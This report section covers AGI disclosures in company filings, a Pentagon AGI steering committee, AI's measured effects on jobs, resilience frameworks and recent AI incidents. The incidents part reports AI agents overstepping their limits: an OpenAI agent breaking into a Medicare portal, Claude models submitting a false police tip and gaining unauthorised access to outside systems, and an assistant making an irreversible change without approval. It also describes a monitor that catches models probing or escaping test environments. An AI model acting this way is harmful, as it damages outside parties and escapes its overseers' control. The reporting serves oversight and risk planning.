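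The researchers then read 444 sentences about AI risk from 50 companies. The companies mentioned legal and competitive risks most often, but were paying more attention to cyberattacks, fraud and technical failures over time. Many statements were generic or gave no details of what the company was doing about the risk. One reason is that a company that has warned investors about a danger is harder to sue if it happens, and a broad warning gives some of this protection without revealing anything useful to competitors.

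If the payroll bureau were a listed company, it could report that an AI agent approves most of its payments, that an outage on payday would cost about £30,000, and that its clerks last ran payday by hand in March and finished two hours late. Investors would learn more from this than from "AI may adversely affect our business, reputation and results", which would be true of almost any firm. They could also compare it with the next year's statement, and the managers would have had to carry out the manual payday exercise before they could write it.

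Few companies mention AGI in their filings. *Big companies are starting to mention smarter-than-human AI in their filings* (2026), by the investment advice company The Motley Fool, counted 29 companies that had mentioned AGI in any SEC filing since January 2023, 21 of which started after June 2025. By contrast, 437 of 515 large companies, or 85%, mentioned AI in annual reports filed in 2026. The AGI count includes all mentions, which may be boasts or goals rather than warnings.

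Even an alarming disclosure may change little. Anthropic warned investors in its leaked share prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to a Reuters report that Basu cites. The same document set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. The warning shows that the company's lawyers thought the risk worth stating, but not how likely its managers think it is or what they would give up to reduce it.

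Filings also don't show what companies do without telling investors, so how often a firm mentions AGI may not reflect how much work it has done to assess the risks. They also don't show whether directors discussed a risk or only approved the wording. Some of the increase since 2022 may come from companies copying each other and from SEC warnings about vague or exaggerated statements. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that companies often under-reported climate and cybersecurity risks until regulators intervened, and that researchers still disagree about whether new rules improved cybersecurity disclosures or only made them longer.

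### The Pentagon's committee on AGI

The US defence department has an explicit legal duty to prepare for AGI. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), part of the annual defence law, required the department to set up a steering committee by 1 April 2026. The deputy secretary of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff co-chair it, and its members include the second-ranking officers of the armed services, four under secretaries and the department's chief AI officer.

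The committee's tasks resemble the stages of a risk assessment. It must forecast how AI might develop towards AGI over several periods, analyse what adversaries might do with it, and examine how advanced AI would affect military commanders, including whether people could override it. It must then write a policy for evaluating, adopting and controlling systems "more advanced than any existing" ones, with measurable goals and an estimate of the money and staff required. It must meet at least every three months and report to Congress by 31 January 2027, and it closes at the end of that year.

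It is unclear whether the committee has done any of this. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) found no public sign by 30 June that the department had set up the committee or that it had met. This is weak evidence of inaction, because the law doesn't require an announcement. In March, Senator Jim Banks wrote to the defence secretary to stress the committee's importance and ask for a briefing within 60 days.

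The committee's design is some cause for concern even if it met on time. Basumallik and colleagues point out that it might meet only three or four times before the report is due, and that the law gives it no staff or budget of its own. Its members are among the busiest people in the department and may delegate the work to subordinates who can draft a report but can't settle a disagreement between services. But because the members are senior, the committee could act on its conclusions if they did take part. Junior experts would probably write a better forecast but have less chance of changing a budget.

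Even a working process can be slow. Under the same defence law, a separate team has until June 2027 to produce a standard method for assessing the AI models the department uses, and until January 2028 to apply it to major systems. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the best models' horizons will be about 12 times as long in January 2028 as in December 2026. Systems with fewer than 500 users a year do not count as major, so the assessments could miss a powerful system that a small team uses for a sensitive purpose.

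### What auditors found

The Pentagon's record with existing AI is a rough guide to how a new committee might fare. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Artificial Intelligence* that the Pentagon's programme for using AI safely and lawfully had 64 planned lines of work and problems with staffing and coordination. Oliverio's *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that the office in charge had filled only three of its ten authorised positions as of February 2026.

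At that time the department reported 378 uses of AI. If the central office had to review them all, each of its three staff would have 126 to review, compared with 38 each in a full team. The armed services and agencies do most of the detailed work themselves, so this calculation overstates the office's workload. But some of them were struggling too. GAO asked ten parts of the department about one AI project each, and three respondents did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's output, as EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports.

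The closest precedent for the steering committee is a working council meant to coordinate the programme. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), the council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025 because officials prioritised other work, and it still has no charter. Four parts of the department told GAO that during this gap they had met problems the council could have helped with. The department accepted GAO's recommendations to define the council's role and deal with the staff shortage.

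That council consisted of working-level officials and had no deadline from Congress, so the steering committee may do better. The law requires the department to publish the unclassified part of the January report. A report that only lists technologies and general principles would suggest that staff wrote it to meet the deadline. Named triggers, with an official responsible for each and money in the next budget, would be evidence that the committee had made decisions.

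## Measured effects on work, output and society

An organisation planning its staffing needs to know which of its work AI could take over and what is already happening to similar jobs elsewhere. Economists have a standard way to estimate the first, and payroll records now provide early evidence of the second.

### Splitting a job into tasks

The usual way to measure a job's exposure to AI comes from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou et al., 2023), which rated the tasks in an American government database of occupations. A task scores 1 if a language model could at least halve the time it takes without lowering the quality, 0.5 if that would also need extra software built around the model, and 0 otherwise. A job's exposure is the average score of its tasks. By these ratings, about 80% of American workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and about 19% had at least half.

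In 2023 the raters had to guess what future software would do, but researchers can now also draw on records of what people use AI for. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) combines the older ratings with the Anthropic Economic Index, which matches requests to Claude with the same list of tasks. The index also separates requests that delegate a task to Claude from those that ask for help doing it. Although it covers only one company's users and relies on Claude to classify the requests, it measures behaviour.

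An organisation can go further by timing its own staff. Suppose the payroll bureau lists a clerk's tasks, rates each one and then runs a trial like the earlier one with 40 finished jobs. The last column includes the time clerks spend checking the AI's work.

| Task | Hours a week now | Rating | Hours in the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter and check hours and pay changes | 12 | 0.5 | 8 |
| Answer questions from clients and employees | 10 | 1 | 5 |
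| Work out unusual cases, such as parental leave | 6 | 0.5 | 6 |
| Confirm changes of account by phone | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Meet clients and train new clerks | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Write letters and reports | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 40 | | 29 |

Weighting the ratings by hours gives the job's exposure:

exposure = (13 × 1 + 18 × 0.5) / 40 = 55%

In the trial, AI saves 11 hours, or 27.5%, which is half the exposure score. Part of the difference comes from unusual cases, where checking the AI's answer takes as long as working it out without AI.

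### Why exposure is not job loss

If the bureau has 12 clerks, the work that now fills their week would take 12 × 29 = 348 hours, enough for 8.7 full-time clerks. Whether three of them lose their jobs depends partly on demand. If the bureau cuts its prices and wins 20% more work, it will need 10.4 clerks, and with 38% more it will need all 12. It also depends on when the hours are saved. If most are saved in the middle of the month, the bureau may still need everyone on payday.

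DG Trésor's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), a French Treasury paper, describes the same two opposing effects: AI can replace workers, but it can also make them productive enough to raise demand for their labour. The paper considers the net effect still uncertain. It cites estimates of the share of jobs exposed to AI that run from 5% to 60%, so a published figure is a poor basis for an organisation's staffing target. The technology news site IO+ reports that for every extra 10 percentage points of "observed exposure", a 2026 measure, projected job growth to 2034 is only 0.6 points lower. This association relies on official-style projections, which could be wrong, but it is far smaller than one job lost for each job exposed.

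Even an employer that wants fewer staff may not dismiss anyone. If two of the bureau's clerks leave each year, it can go from 12 clerks to nine in 18 months by not replacing them. An outside economist would find no redundancies, and the only sign of the cut would be that three jobs were never advertised.

### Young workers in America

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found this pattern in records from ADP, which runs payroll for American employers. Their main sample runs from January 2021 to June 2026 and includes 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month, all at firms present for the whole period. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure and measured how employment in each group had changed since ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

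Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. The headline figure compares the two:

shortfall = 1 − 0.89 / 1.10 = 19%

Young people's employment in exposed jobs is 19% lower than it would be if it had kept pace with their employment in other jobs. This does not mean that 19% of them lost work, as total employment in the age group fell by only 1.9%. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. But the shortfall among young people has grown from 15% in July 2025.

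The fall in young workers' employment in the most exposed jobs comes almost entirely from employers hiring fewer of them. Those already in these jobs did not start leaving or losing them more often. Employment fell most where people hand tasks over to AI, and was flat or rising where they mainly use AI for help. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, likewise suggest that AI's effects may be appearing as slower hiring rather than higher unemployment, so a planner who watches only the unemployment rate could miss them.

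It is harder to establish whether AI is the cause. The next table compares young workers' employment growth in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI and the fifth least exposed, after adjusting for other differences between the occupations.

| Adjusted for | Gap in employment growth (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
| Working from home | −15.2 |
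| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 |
| All three | −8.0 |

With all three adjustments, the 95% interval runs from about −19 to +3, so there may be no gap. The data can't show whether education is a rival explanation or the way AI has its effect. Graduates could have been struggling for some other reason, but language models are also good at the textbook knowledge that new graduates bring to an employer.

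Iscenko and Millet (2026) argue that an earlier version of the finding was not an early effect of AI. Exposed and less exposed jobs did follow different paths before ChatGPT, especially around the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that exposed young workers were back at roughly their pre-pandemic position by November 2022, and that the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), their own summary, cautions that the gap is smaller in national surveys and that estimates that allow for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to the choice of method. AI probably explains some of the shortfall, but nobody knows how much.

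### France, Sweden and the call centres

Evidence from Sweden makes it less likely that the American pattern is specific to ADP's clients. AlphaGalileo's *Generative AI is making it harder for young people* describes a study of Sweden's whole workforce up to June 2025. Within the same employer, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations fell by 6.5% relative to less exposed ones. This comparison rules out the explanation that exposed workers happened to be at struggling firms. The researchers attribute the overall fall in job advertisements mainly to a weak economy.

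In October 2026 the French central bank published *Generative AI*, a study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues. It found that since the end of 2022, permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in occupations where AI can most easily do or assist the work. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the shortfall at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) reports a 28% fall in junior hiring in office occupations.

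The 75,000 missing contracts can't be counted as 75,000 lost jobs, because some of the young people may have found temporary work or a different occupation. Fewer contracts are also ending, which leaves employers with fewer posts to fill. Bergeaud and colleagues found that firms that say they use AI intensively don't differ significantly from others in total employment.

Call centres are a harder test because chatbots can do much of the job. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* puts worldwide headcount 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. In the 70 quarterly readings since 2009, headcount was lower than a year earlier only in the last eight. Before ChatGPT, call-centre employment in middle-income countries rose along with other office work. It has since stalled or declined while other office work has kept growing, so a general slump is an unlikely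 cause.

By contrast, Rogelberg reports in *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* that overseas call-centre employment is still growing fast, and quotes an economist who thinks AI is fuelling the growth. Both accounts could be partly right, since the decline began in rich countries and companies may be moving work abroad as well as automating it. Either way, a 5.3% decline in under three years is gradual for one of the jobs most exposed to AI.

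In the middle-income countries that Revelio Labs studied, half of the people who leave call centres for other jobs go to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for lower pay. Only 10.8% move into technical support, customer success, or software and data, where median pay is 7% to 13% higher.

### What the payroll bureau should do about trainees

A hiring freeze would be a mistake for the bureau, although these studies make it look like the painless way to adjust. Suppose a trainee needs two years to learn to check the AI's work. If the bureau hires nobody, it will have nine clerks after 18 months and eight after 24. Even a trainee who starts today will therefore be ready only after the bureau has fallen below the 8.7 clerks it needs. The bureau can hire fewer trainees than before, but it needs to keep hiring some.

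AI may also be taking over the simple cases that trainees used to learn on, so the bureau should set some aside for trainees to do by hand. This takes a little time each week and preserves the skill that clerks would need to run payday without the AI.

The call-centre figures are relevant to how the bureau spends the £30,000 it has planned for retraining. A general office course would prepare clerks for the jobs that pay former call-centre staff less. Training them to handle disputed tax cases or to test payroll software would probably serve them better, whether they stay or leave.

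### Twice the code, 30% more releases

Programmers have used AI more heavily than most workers, so software development shows what happens when one part of a job gets much faster. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered staff to double their output with AI. Proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise.

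This is a good result, but the firm had made output a target, and developers can meet it by splitting their work into smaller changes. Doubling the number of changes also doubles the number of reversals if their share stays constant. At a 2% reversal rate, going from 100 changes to 200 raises reversals from two to four, and somebody has to find and fix the fault behind each one.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026).

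A simple model shows how both figures could hold. Suppose writing code is 36% of the work behind a release, AI makes it 2.8 times as fast, and everything else takes as long as before:

releases compared with before = 1 / (0.64 + 0.36 / 2.8) = 1.3

If coding is 36% of the work behind a release, even infinitely fast coding would raise releases by only 56% (1 / 0.64), unless AI also sped up design, review and testing. The 36% is chosen to fit the data, and the real cause may be different. Perhaps developers are writing more code that they never intend to release.

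A staffing plan depends heavily on which measure of output it uses. A manager who saw code changes double might conclude that half the developers could do the job. But a 30% rise in releases would justify cutting at most 23% of developers if the number of releases is to return to its earlier level, and the weak downloads suggest that some of the extra releases had little value. The payroll bureau should count correct payslips delivered on time rather than queries its AI has answered.

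Programming employment is falling in both France and the United States while the value the industry adds is rising, according to *With the rise of generative artificial intelligence, digital investment is contributing more* (2026) by INSEE, the French statistics office. These figures cover the whole industry and can't show how much of the change comes from AI.

### How slow is adoption?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that effects like these will spread over decades, even if AI's abilities grow quickly. Developers have to turn new methods into useful products, people have to learn to use them, and organisations have to rearrange their work around them. A better model doesn't remove the delays from these steps. They expect the longest delays where mistakes are dangerous. They cite a tool for predicting sepsis that looked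 accurate in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

French firms have been quick to try generative AI but slow to benefit from it. Genre and Parpais (2026) report that 67% of firms with at least 20 employees used it in early 2026, but only 31% of those, or about 21% of all such firms, had seen productivity gains. When naming the main obstacle to using AI more, firms most often chose a lack of uses for it (38%).

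Firms' expectations don't clearly show how AI will affect employment. Genre and Parpais write that firms in the same survey expect AI to reduce employment moderately over the next three years. Banque de France (2026) describes a euro-area survey in which manufacturing and service firms that use AI more intensively expect faster employment growth, but this may only mean that growing firms have more money to spend on AI.

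Narayanan and Kapoor have since clarified, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), that "normal" does not mean the effects will be small or predictable. Later that year they wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with Kokotajlo, Lifland and others who expect much faster change. Both sides agree that AI able to do everything people can would not be a normal technology if it arrived and came into use this decade. Their remaining disagreement is largely about whether that will happen.

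Adoption could be faster if AI can do whole jobs, because much of the delay comes from fitting a tool into a job that a person still does. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a "drop-in remote worker" would avoid most of that delay. It would use the same email, files and software as a new employee, so the employer would have to change little. New firms could also start without staff and take customers from firms that adapt slowly.

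The clerk's task list shows how suddenly this could happen. As long as phoning and meeting people take nine hours a week per clerk, the bureau needs at least 2.7 clerks (12 × 9 / 40), however good AI becomes at the other tasks. Once AI can also phone and meet people, the number could drop to almost zero.

Some delays would remain. A bank may insist on a named person who can authorise payments, an insurer may refuse to cover an AI working alone, and clients may want somebody to blame. These obstacles could last for years in payroll and longer in medicine.

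Narayanan and Kapoor are more convincing about AI that helps people with parts of their jobs, because that is the kind of AI the evidence so far covers. We can infer little from it about AI that could do whole jobs, because hardly any employer has had the chance to use such AI. The bureau can plan its next two years around gradual change, but it should also watch for a competitor that runs payroll with no clerks. Such a firm would barely show up in the average adoption rate or in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' main sample, which follows only established employers.

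### Measuring what a society can withstand

The damage from a given AI system depends partly on where people use it. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring how a country itself affects the risk, under three headings. It tests a prototype on Australia, for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological attacks.

| Heading | What it covers | Results for Australia |
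|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Conditions that make a society easier to harm | Internet use is at 97.1%; 30.5% of firms with ten or more staff had cyber incidents (OECD average 19.5%) |
| Coping capacity | Means of responding straight after a shock | A national centre responds around the clock; 1.8 million developers use GitHub, a site for sharing code |
| Adaptive capacity | Longer-term measures that reduce the risk or the harm | 70% of businesses take preventive steps; 15% of government bodies met required practices in 2024 |

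The results are hard to interpret, as Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge. They had no standard for adequate resilience and no other country to compare Australia with, so they gave no overall score. Some indicators are also weak. Most developers on GitHub are not security specialists, and a high rate of reported incidents may be partly because firms are good at noticing them. One international index puts Australia in its top tier for cybersecurity, which is hard to reconcile with the 15%.

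The exercise still found specific problems to fix. For example, Australia did not require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen orders, and its government bodies could follow their own security rules. Fixing both problems would be worthwhile however AI develops.

Gandhi and colleagues suggest that developers could use such assessments to set stronger safeguards in less prepared countries. That would work for some harms, but an attacker in a well-prepared country can use AI against a poorly prepared one, so safeguards would often have to be strong enough everywhere to protect the least prepared likely target.

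The prototype leaves out two of the largest concerns about AGI. The researchers considered including loss of control but found the definitions too undeveloped, and the prototype has no indicators for lost work. Its three headings would suit lost work quite well, though. A town council could count the share of local jobs that are clerical (vulnerability), the weeks it takes to receive a first unemployment payment (coping capacity) and the places on local retraining courses (adaptive capacity). It could also count entry-level vacancies, since each employer may have a good reason to hire one fewer trainee while the town loses its main route into office work.

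### What a company adds or takes away

A company also affects how well everyone else can cope. In *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026) adapted the framework to assess this effect for companies that supply AI agents. They defined 16 indicators: four for vulnerability, such as how much agents may do without approval; four for coping capacity, such as ways to stop an agent; and eight for adaptive capacity, such as public reporting of incidents. They then searched 21 public Microsoft documents for 306 keywords and kept 142 relevant passages.

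Microsoft's documents were strongest on measures that also help it sell products, including agent identities, capability tests and defensive security tools. They were weaker on commitments that could cost it money, such as fixed limits on dangerous abilities, emergency shutdown, and compensation for people an agent harms. Simons and colleagues expect other companies with similar incentives to show much the same pattern, but they examined only Microsoft.

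The paper describes its result as a profile of what Microsoft discloses, not a score. A second team still needs to check the coding. The paper concludes at one point that the documents do not cover rapid intervention, but its own table lists a Microsoft feature that detects and stops risky actions by agents. Nobody has yet tested whether companies that do well on the indicators have fewer or milder incidents.

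Even so, the indicators raise questions that an ordinary risk assessment tends to miss because other people bear the losses. When the payroll bureau's agent fails, the bureau loses some money, but a client's employee may miss a rent payment. The bureau could promise an emergency advance within 24 hours to anyone its agent leaves unpaid, and it could tell other bureaus how each failure happened. Neither step would reduce the bureau's own expected loss much, and the promise might increase it.

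## Incidents and sudden capability gains as warnings

When the payroll bureau's agent fails, the bureau has at least chosen to use it. But in June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website whose operator had no say in what the agent did or how OpenAI supervised it. An incident like this proves that a kind of failure can happen, but not how frequently it does. Knowing that it can happen is often enough to justify a cheap precaution.

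### The Medicare breach

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament.

| Stage | Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | By June | OpenAI's internal agents could break into a real website without a person directing them |
| Event | 19 June | An agent researching medical spending failed to get non-public data from one public body, then broke into a Medicare statistics portal run by another, Services Australia |
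| Detection | By 12 August | OpenAI's security team recorded the breach after reviewing "billions" of past runs |
| Disclosure | 10 September | OpenAI emailed a Services Australia inbox meant for tip-offs from the public |
| | 24 September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made the breach public |
| Response | Afterwards | The government set up a taskforce and a rapid review, and gained an argument for the AI safety law it wants in 2027 |

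The known damage was small. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent took public and non-public files, but that OpenAI found no evidence it had reached patients' records. Albanese gave a similar assurance, qualified with "at this stage" (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). Three other government systems may also have been affected (Hollingworth, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, 2026).

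OpenAI caused most of the delay, emailing the agency 83 days after the breach. It took up to 54 days to record the incident, then knew about it for at least 29 days before telling the agency. In *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, Kobie (2026) reports Albanese's criticism of this delay. The Australian side also lost time. The email arrived at 2.42am, staff first saw it about 36 hours later in a daily check of the inbox, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

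A risk register listing only the AI systems an organisation had bought would not have covered this breach. The payroll bureau should therefore treat other people's AI agents as a hazard to its website. It should also publish a security contact and have somebody read the messages at weekends, which costs almost nothing.

The agent was running without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, so the breach is weak evidence about what a customer's agent would do. But consumer products can cause a milder version of the same problem. Australia's signals intelligence agency, ASD (2026), described an AI assistant that booked gym classes further ahead than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list without its user's approval, and could not undo the removal. Both agents had ordinary tasks, which shows that an agent can cause harm even when its instructions are harmless.

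### Months to notice

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes the company's model, Claude, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, exploiting a basic software flaw, and working around restrictions on data. Some of the websites involved belonged to American federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic says the real-world impact was minimal.

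In one of the incidents, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems. One of these was earlier and more serious than the false tip, and took even longer to find.

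| Stage | False police tip | Access to an outside system |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Claude could fill in and submit forms on live websites | Claude could carry out cyberattacks in tests |
| Event | July 2026 | January 2026 |
| Detection | Up to two months later | August 2026 |
| Public disclosure | October 2026 | September 2026 |
| Response | Anthropic suspended live internet access in its internal evaluations | Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts for similar cases |

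In the January incident, Claude was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which the company believed this could have happened. The search found three incidents but missed the fourth because it had overlooked a set of transcripts. Staff found those transcripts while gathering material for an outside review by METR.

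The wider search first flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed them. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. This is fairly reassuring, though here too Claude was judging models like itself.

The victim of an AI incident can't count on the developer to notice it first. When an OpenAI agent spent days breaking into Hugging Face, OpenAI noticed only after others had contained the threat and alerted the FBI, according to people familiar with the investigation cited in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*. The payroll bureau's daily check against bank records would reveal a wrong payment within a day, no matter whose agent caused it.

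### The rush to patch and the November outages

AI can also disrupt an organisation by finding flaws in software the organisation already uses. In autumn 2026, AI helped researchers find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many of the world's websites, and a bug in Java, which many large companies rely on. The PHP alert came in October, and on 17 November US authorities urged organisations to install a Java update. Several large systems failed during the same weeks, and *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) collected explanations for these failures.

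| November 2026 | What failed | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|
| 11th | Microsoft 365 | A server upgrade, and a hidden defect in a network fix that Microsoft had begun installing in the summer |
| 13th | Federal Aviation Administration network, which stopped flights for over four hours | A network malfunction |
| 16th | Transactions at JPMorgan Chase | A software bug |
| 17th | Apple's App Store and other services | An internal update |
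| 17th | A classified network at the National Security Agency (NSA) | Routine maintenance, according to the NSA |

The US government said there was "zero" indication that the outages were linked or that attackers had caused them. Microsoft said that its outage did not come from AI or AI agents. The NSA's outage was the only one that an official connected to the PHP alert, which concerned flaws that AI had helped to find. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that patching after the alert had caused some systems to "not come back up" as expected.

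Recording the whole cluster as AI incidents would therefore mean counting mostly ordinary software failures. But there was at least one attack that month, a breach of an unclassified CIA system, according to a person familiar with the case.

These events show that patching quickly has its own risk. Suppose an untested update has a 3% chance of causing a payday outage, which would cost the payroll bureau £30,000. A week of testing would remove that risk but leave the flaw open in the meantime, and a break-in would cost £400,000.

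break-even chance of a break-in = 3% × £30,000 / £400,000 = 0.23%

If the chance of a break-in during that week is above 0.23%, the bureau should install the update at once. A flaw that criminals are already using would probably meet that test, but one in a program with no internet connection probably wouldn't. Google has reported that attackers now use language models to study a patch and work out which flaw it repairs. As that gets faster, waiting a week will become harder to justify. The bureau can make quick patching safer by keeping a working copy of the old system and, where it can, not installing updates the day before payday.

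### A migration of years and a warning of weeks

Replacing the cryptography that protects internet traffic takes much longer than installing a patch. Organisations had already begun moving to post-quantum cryptography, which they expect to withstand future quantum computers. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) gave an early sign that AI might complicate the move, and much more evidence followed in the autumn.

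| Stage | Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | 28 July | Anthropic reported that Claude had helped to weaken HAWK, a proposed post-quantum scheme, and a cut-down version of a common cipher; neither result affected systems in use |
| Discovery shared | 16 November | Anthropic privately showed cryptographers new results on lattices, the mathematics behind the main US post-quantum standards |
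| Disclosure | 30 November | Anthropic published the results, and a panel of cryptographers published its assessment |
| Official warning | 2 December | The NSA said that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some cryptography already in use |
| Response | 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI said that each had found such weaknesses, and brought forward their own migrations |

The lattice results are separate from the discoveries behind the NSA's warning. They concern the new cryptography, while the NSA was warning about the old. Otto's first report on the warning, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (2026), linked it to the lattice papers. The next day Ollie Whitehouse, of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told journalists that the two were "not in the same ballpark" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic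 research*). A firm that confused them might have postponed its migration because the new standards seemed weak, and so kept the systems with the more urgent problem.

The panel found that the new standards still hold. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains that the cost of Anthropic's attack grows more slowly than experts had expected as the lattices get larger. The attack is still impractical at the sizes people use. Even against the smallest versions of the standards, it would need far more than 2^1000 operations on a quantum computer. Older attacks need far fewer operations, but they are also far out of reach. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When*, points out that weakening a mathematical assumption doesn't necessarily break the systems built on it.

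The panel expects the attack to improve but does not yet know whether improvements would threaten the standards in practice. It advises organisations to continue migrating, choose the highest security level they can support, combine schemes that rest on different mathematics, and design systems so that any scheme can be replaced quickly.

The warnings were short compared with the work they called for. The cryptographers had two weeks with the lattice results before publication. The NSA issued its advisory 30 days before a rule requiring new purchases for US national security systems to use quantum-resistant cryptography. By contrast, an executive order this year gave federal agencies until 2030 to finish migrating, five years earlier than before, and Google is aiming for 2029. The NCSC has not changed the British timetable, which allows until the end of 2030 for the highest-priority systems.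 Even Anthropic and OpenAI, which knew about the weaknesses before almost anyone else, need months. According to their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), they had planned to finish "several years out" and now aim for the first half of 2027.

Outsiders can't tell how long they have before another laboratory catches up, because the two companies are not publishing their methods or the dates of their discoveries. Epoch AI measured a lag of six to seven months between open and closed models in cybersecurity. A similar lag, counted from early December, would end around June 2027, three and a half years before the British deadline. The comparison is rough, since Epoch measured released models on other kinds of work. The announcement may also help rivals, because they now know there is something to find.

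Most firms probably have more time than this suggests. Whitehouse does not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery, and says the public should not worry about bank accounts. Organisations with long-lived secrets have less time, because the NSA, quoted in Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026), says adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. Finishing a migration in 2030 will not protect a file that somebody copied in 2026 and must stay secret until 2046.

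The payroll bureau gets most of its encryption from suppliers. About 70% of British internet traffic already has post-quantum protection, and services that update automatically will add it. The bureau's main job is to list where it uses encryption, ask its bank and software suppliers when they will migrate, and find any old equipment that can't be updated. It should do this now because the next warning may not leave enough time to replace that equipment.

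### What companies changed

Anthropic's most direct answer to slow detection is automatic monitoring. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for a model probing or trying to escape its test environment, or getting unexpected internet access. The classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. This could cut detection time from months to seconds for the attempts it recognises, but its usefulness depends heavily on how many it misses. OpenAI has also accepted commercial costs, most visibly when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. After the cryptography discoveries, both companies restricted access to the findings and began adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks.

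Adopters have to set their own limits. The gym's booking system let an assistant make a change it couldn't undo, which requiring approval first would have prevented. The payroll bureau could let its agent read records and draft payments freely, but require a clerk's approval before it deletes a record, changes an account or contacts anyone outside the firm.

Boards are also under pressure to spend more on security and reliability. Goldstein (2026), in *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI*, argues that the November outages exposed a weakness in how boards think about returns on investment. NCSC's *Cyber chief* warns of AI-powered attacks on British critical infrastructure within two years and blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving organisations exposed. Both sources call for boards to act, but they are only weak evidence that boards have done so.

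Part of the difficulty is that spending on reliability seems to earn nothing until something fails. But on the bureau's earlier estimate for a payday outage, a backup connection that halved the chance of one would be worth £6,000 a year.

### Why a count is not a rate

Public databases of AI incidents depend on what companies notice and choose to disclose, and on what journalists report, so they can't be read like accident statistics. Their entries also don't always correspond to single events. OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Uncovers Cryptographic Vulnerabilities, Raising Security Concerns* (2026) is an AI-written entry about Anthropic's July findings, which the OECD's monitor classed as a hazard because no harm had occurred. OECD's *AI System 'Mythos' Uncovers Vulnerabilities in Encryption Standards, Raising Security Concerns* (2026) covers the same findings and adds unrelated attacks on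 Hugging Face and Modal Labs. Anyone counting entries would count the findings twice and treat the attacks as part of them.

Even a clean count depends on four quantities:

reported incidents = uses × incident rate × share noticed × share reported

Suppose two developers each run their agents 100 million times.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents per million uses | 1 | 5 |
| Actual incidents | 100 | 500 |
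| Share noticed | 80% | 20% |
| Share of those reported | 50% | 20% |
| Reported incidents | 40 | 20 |

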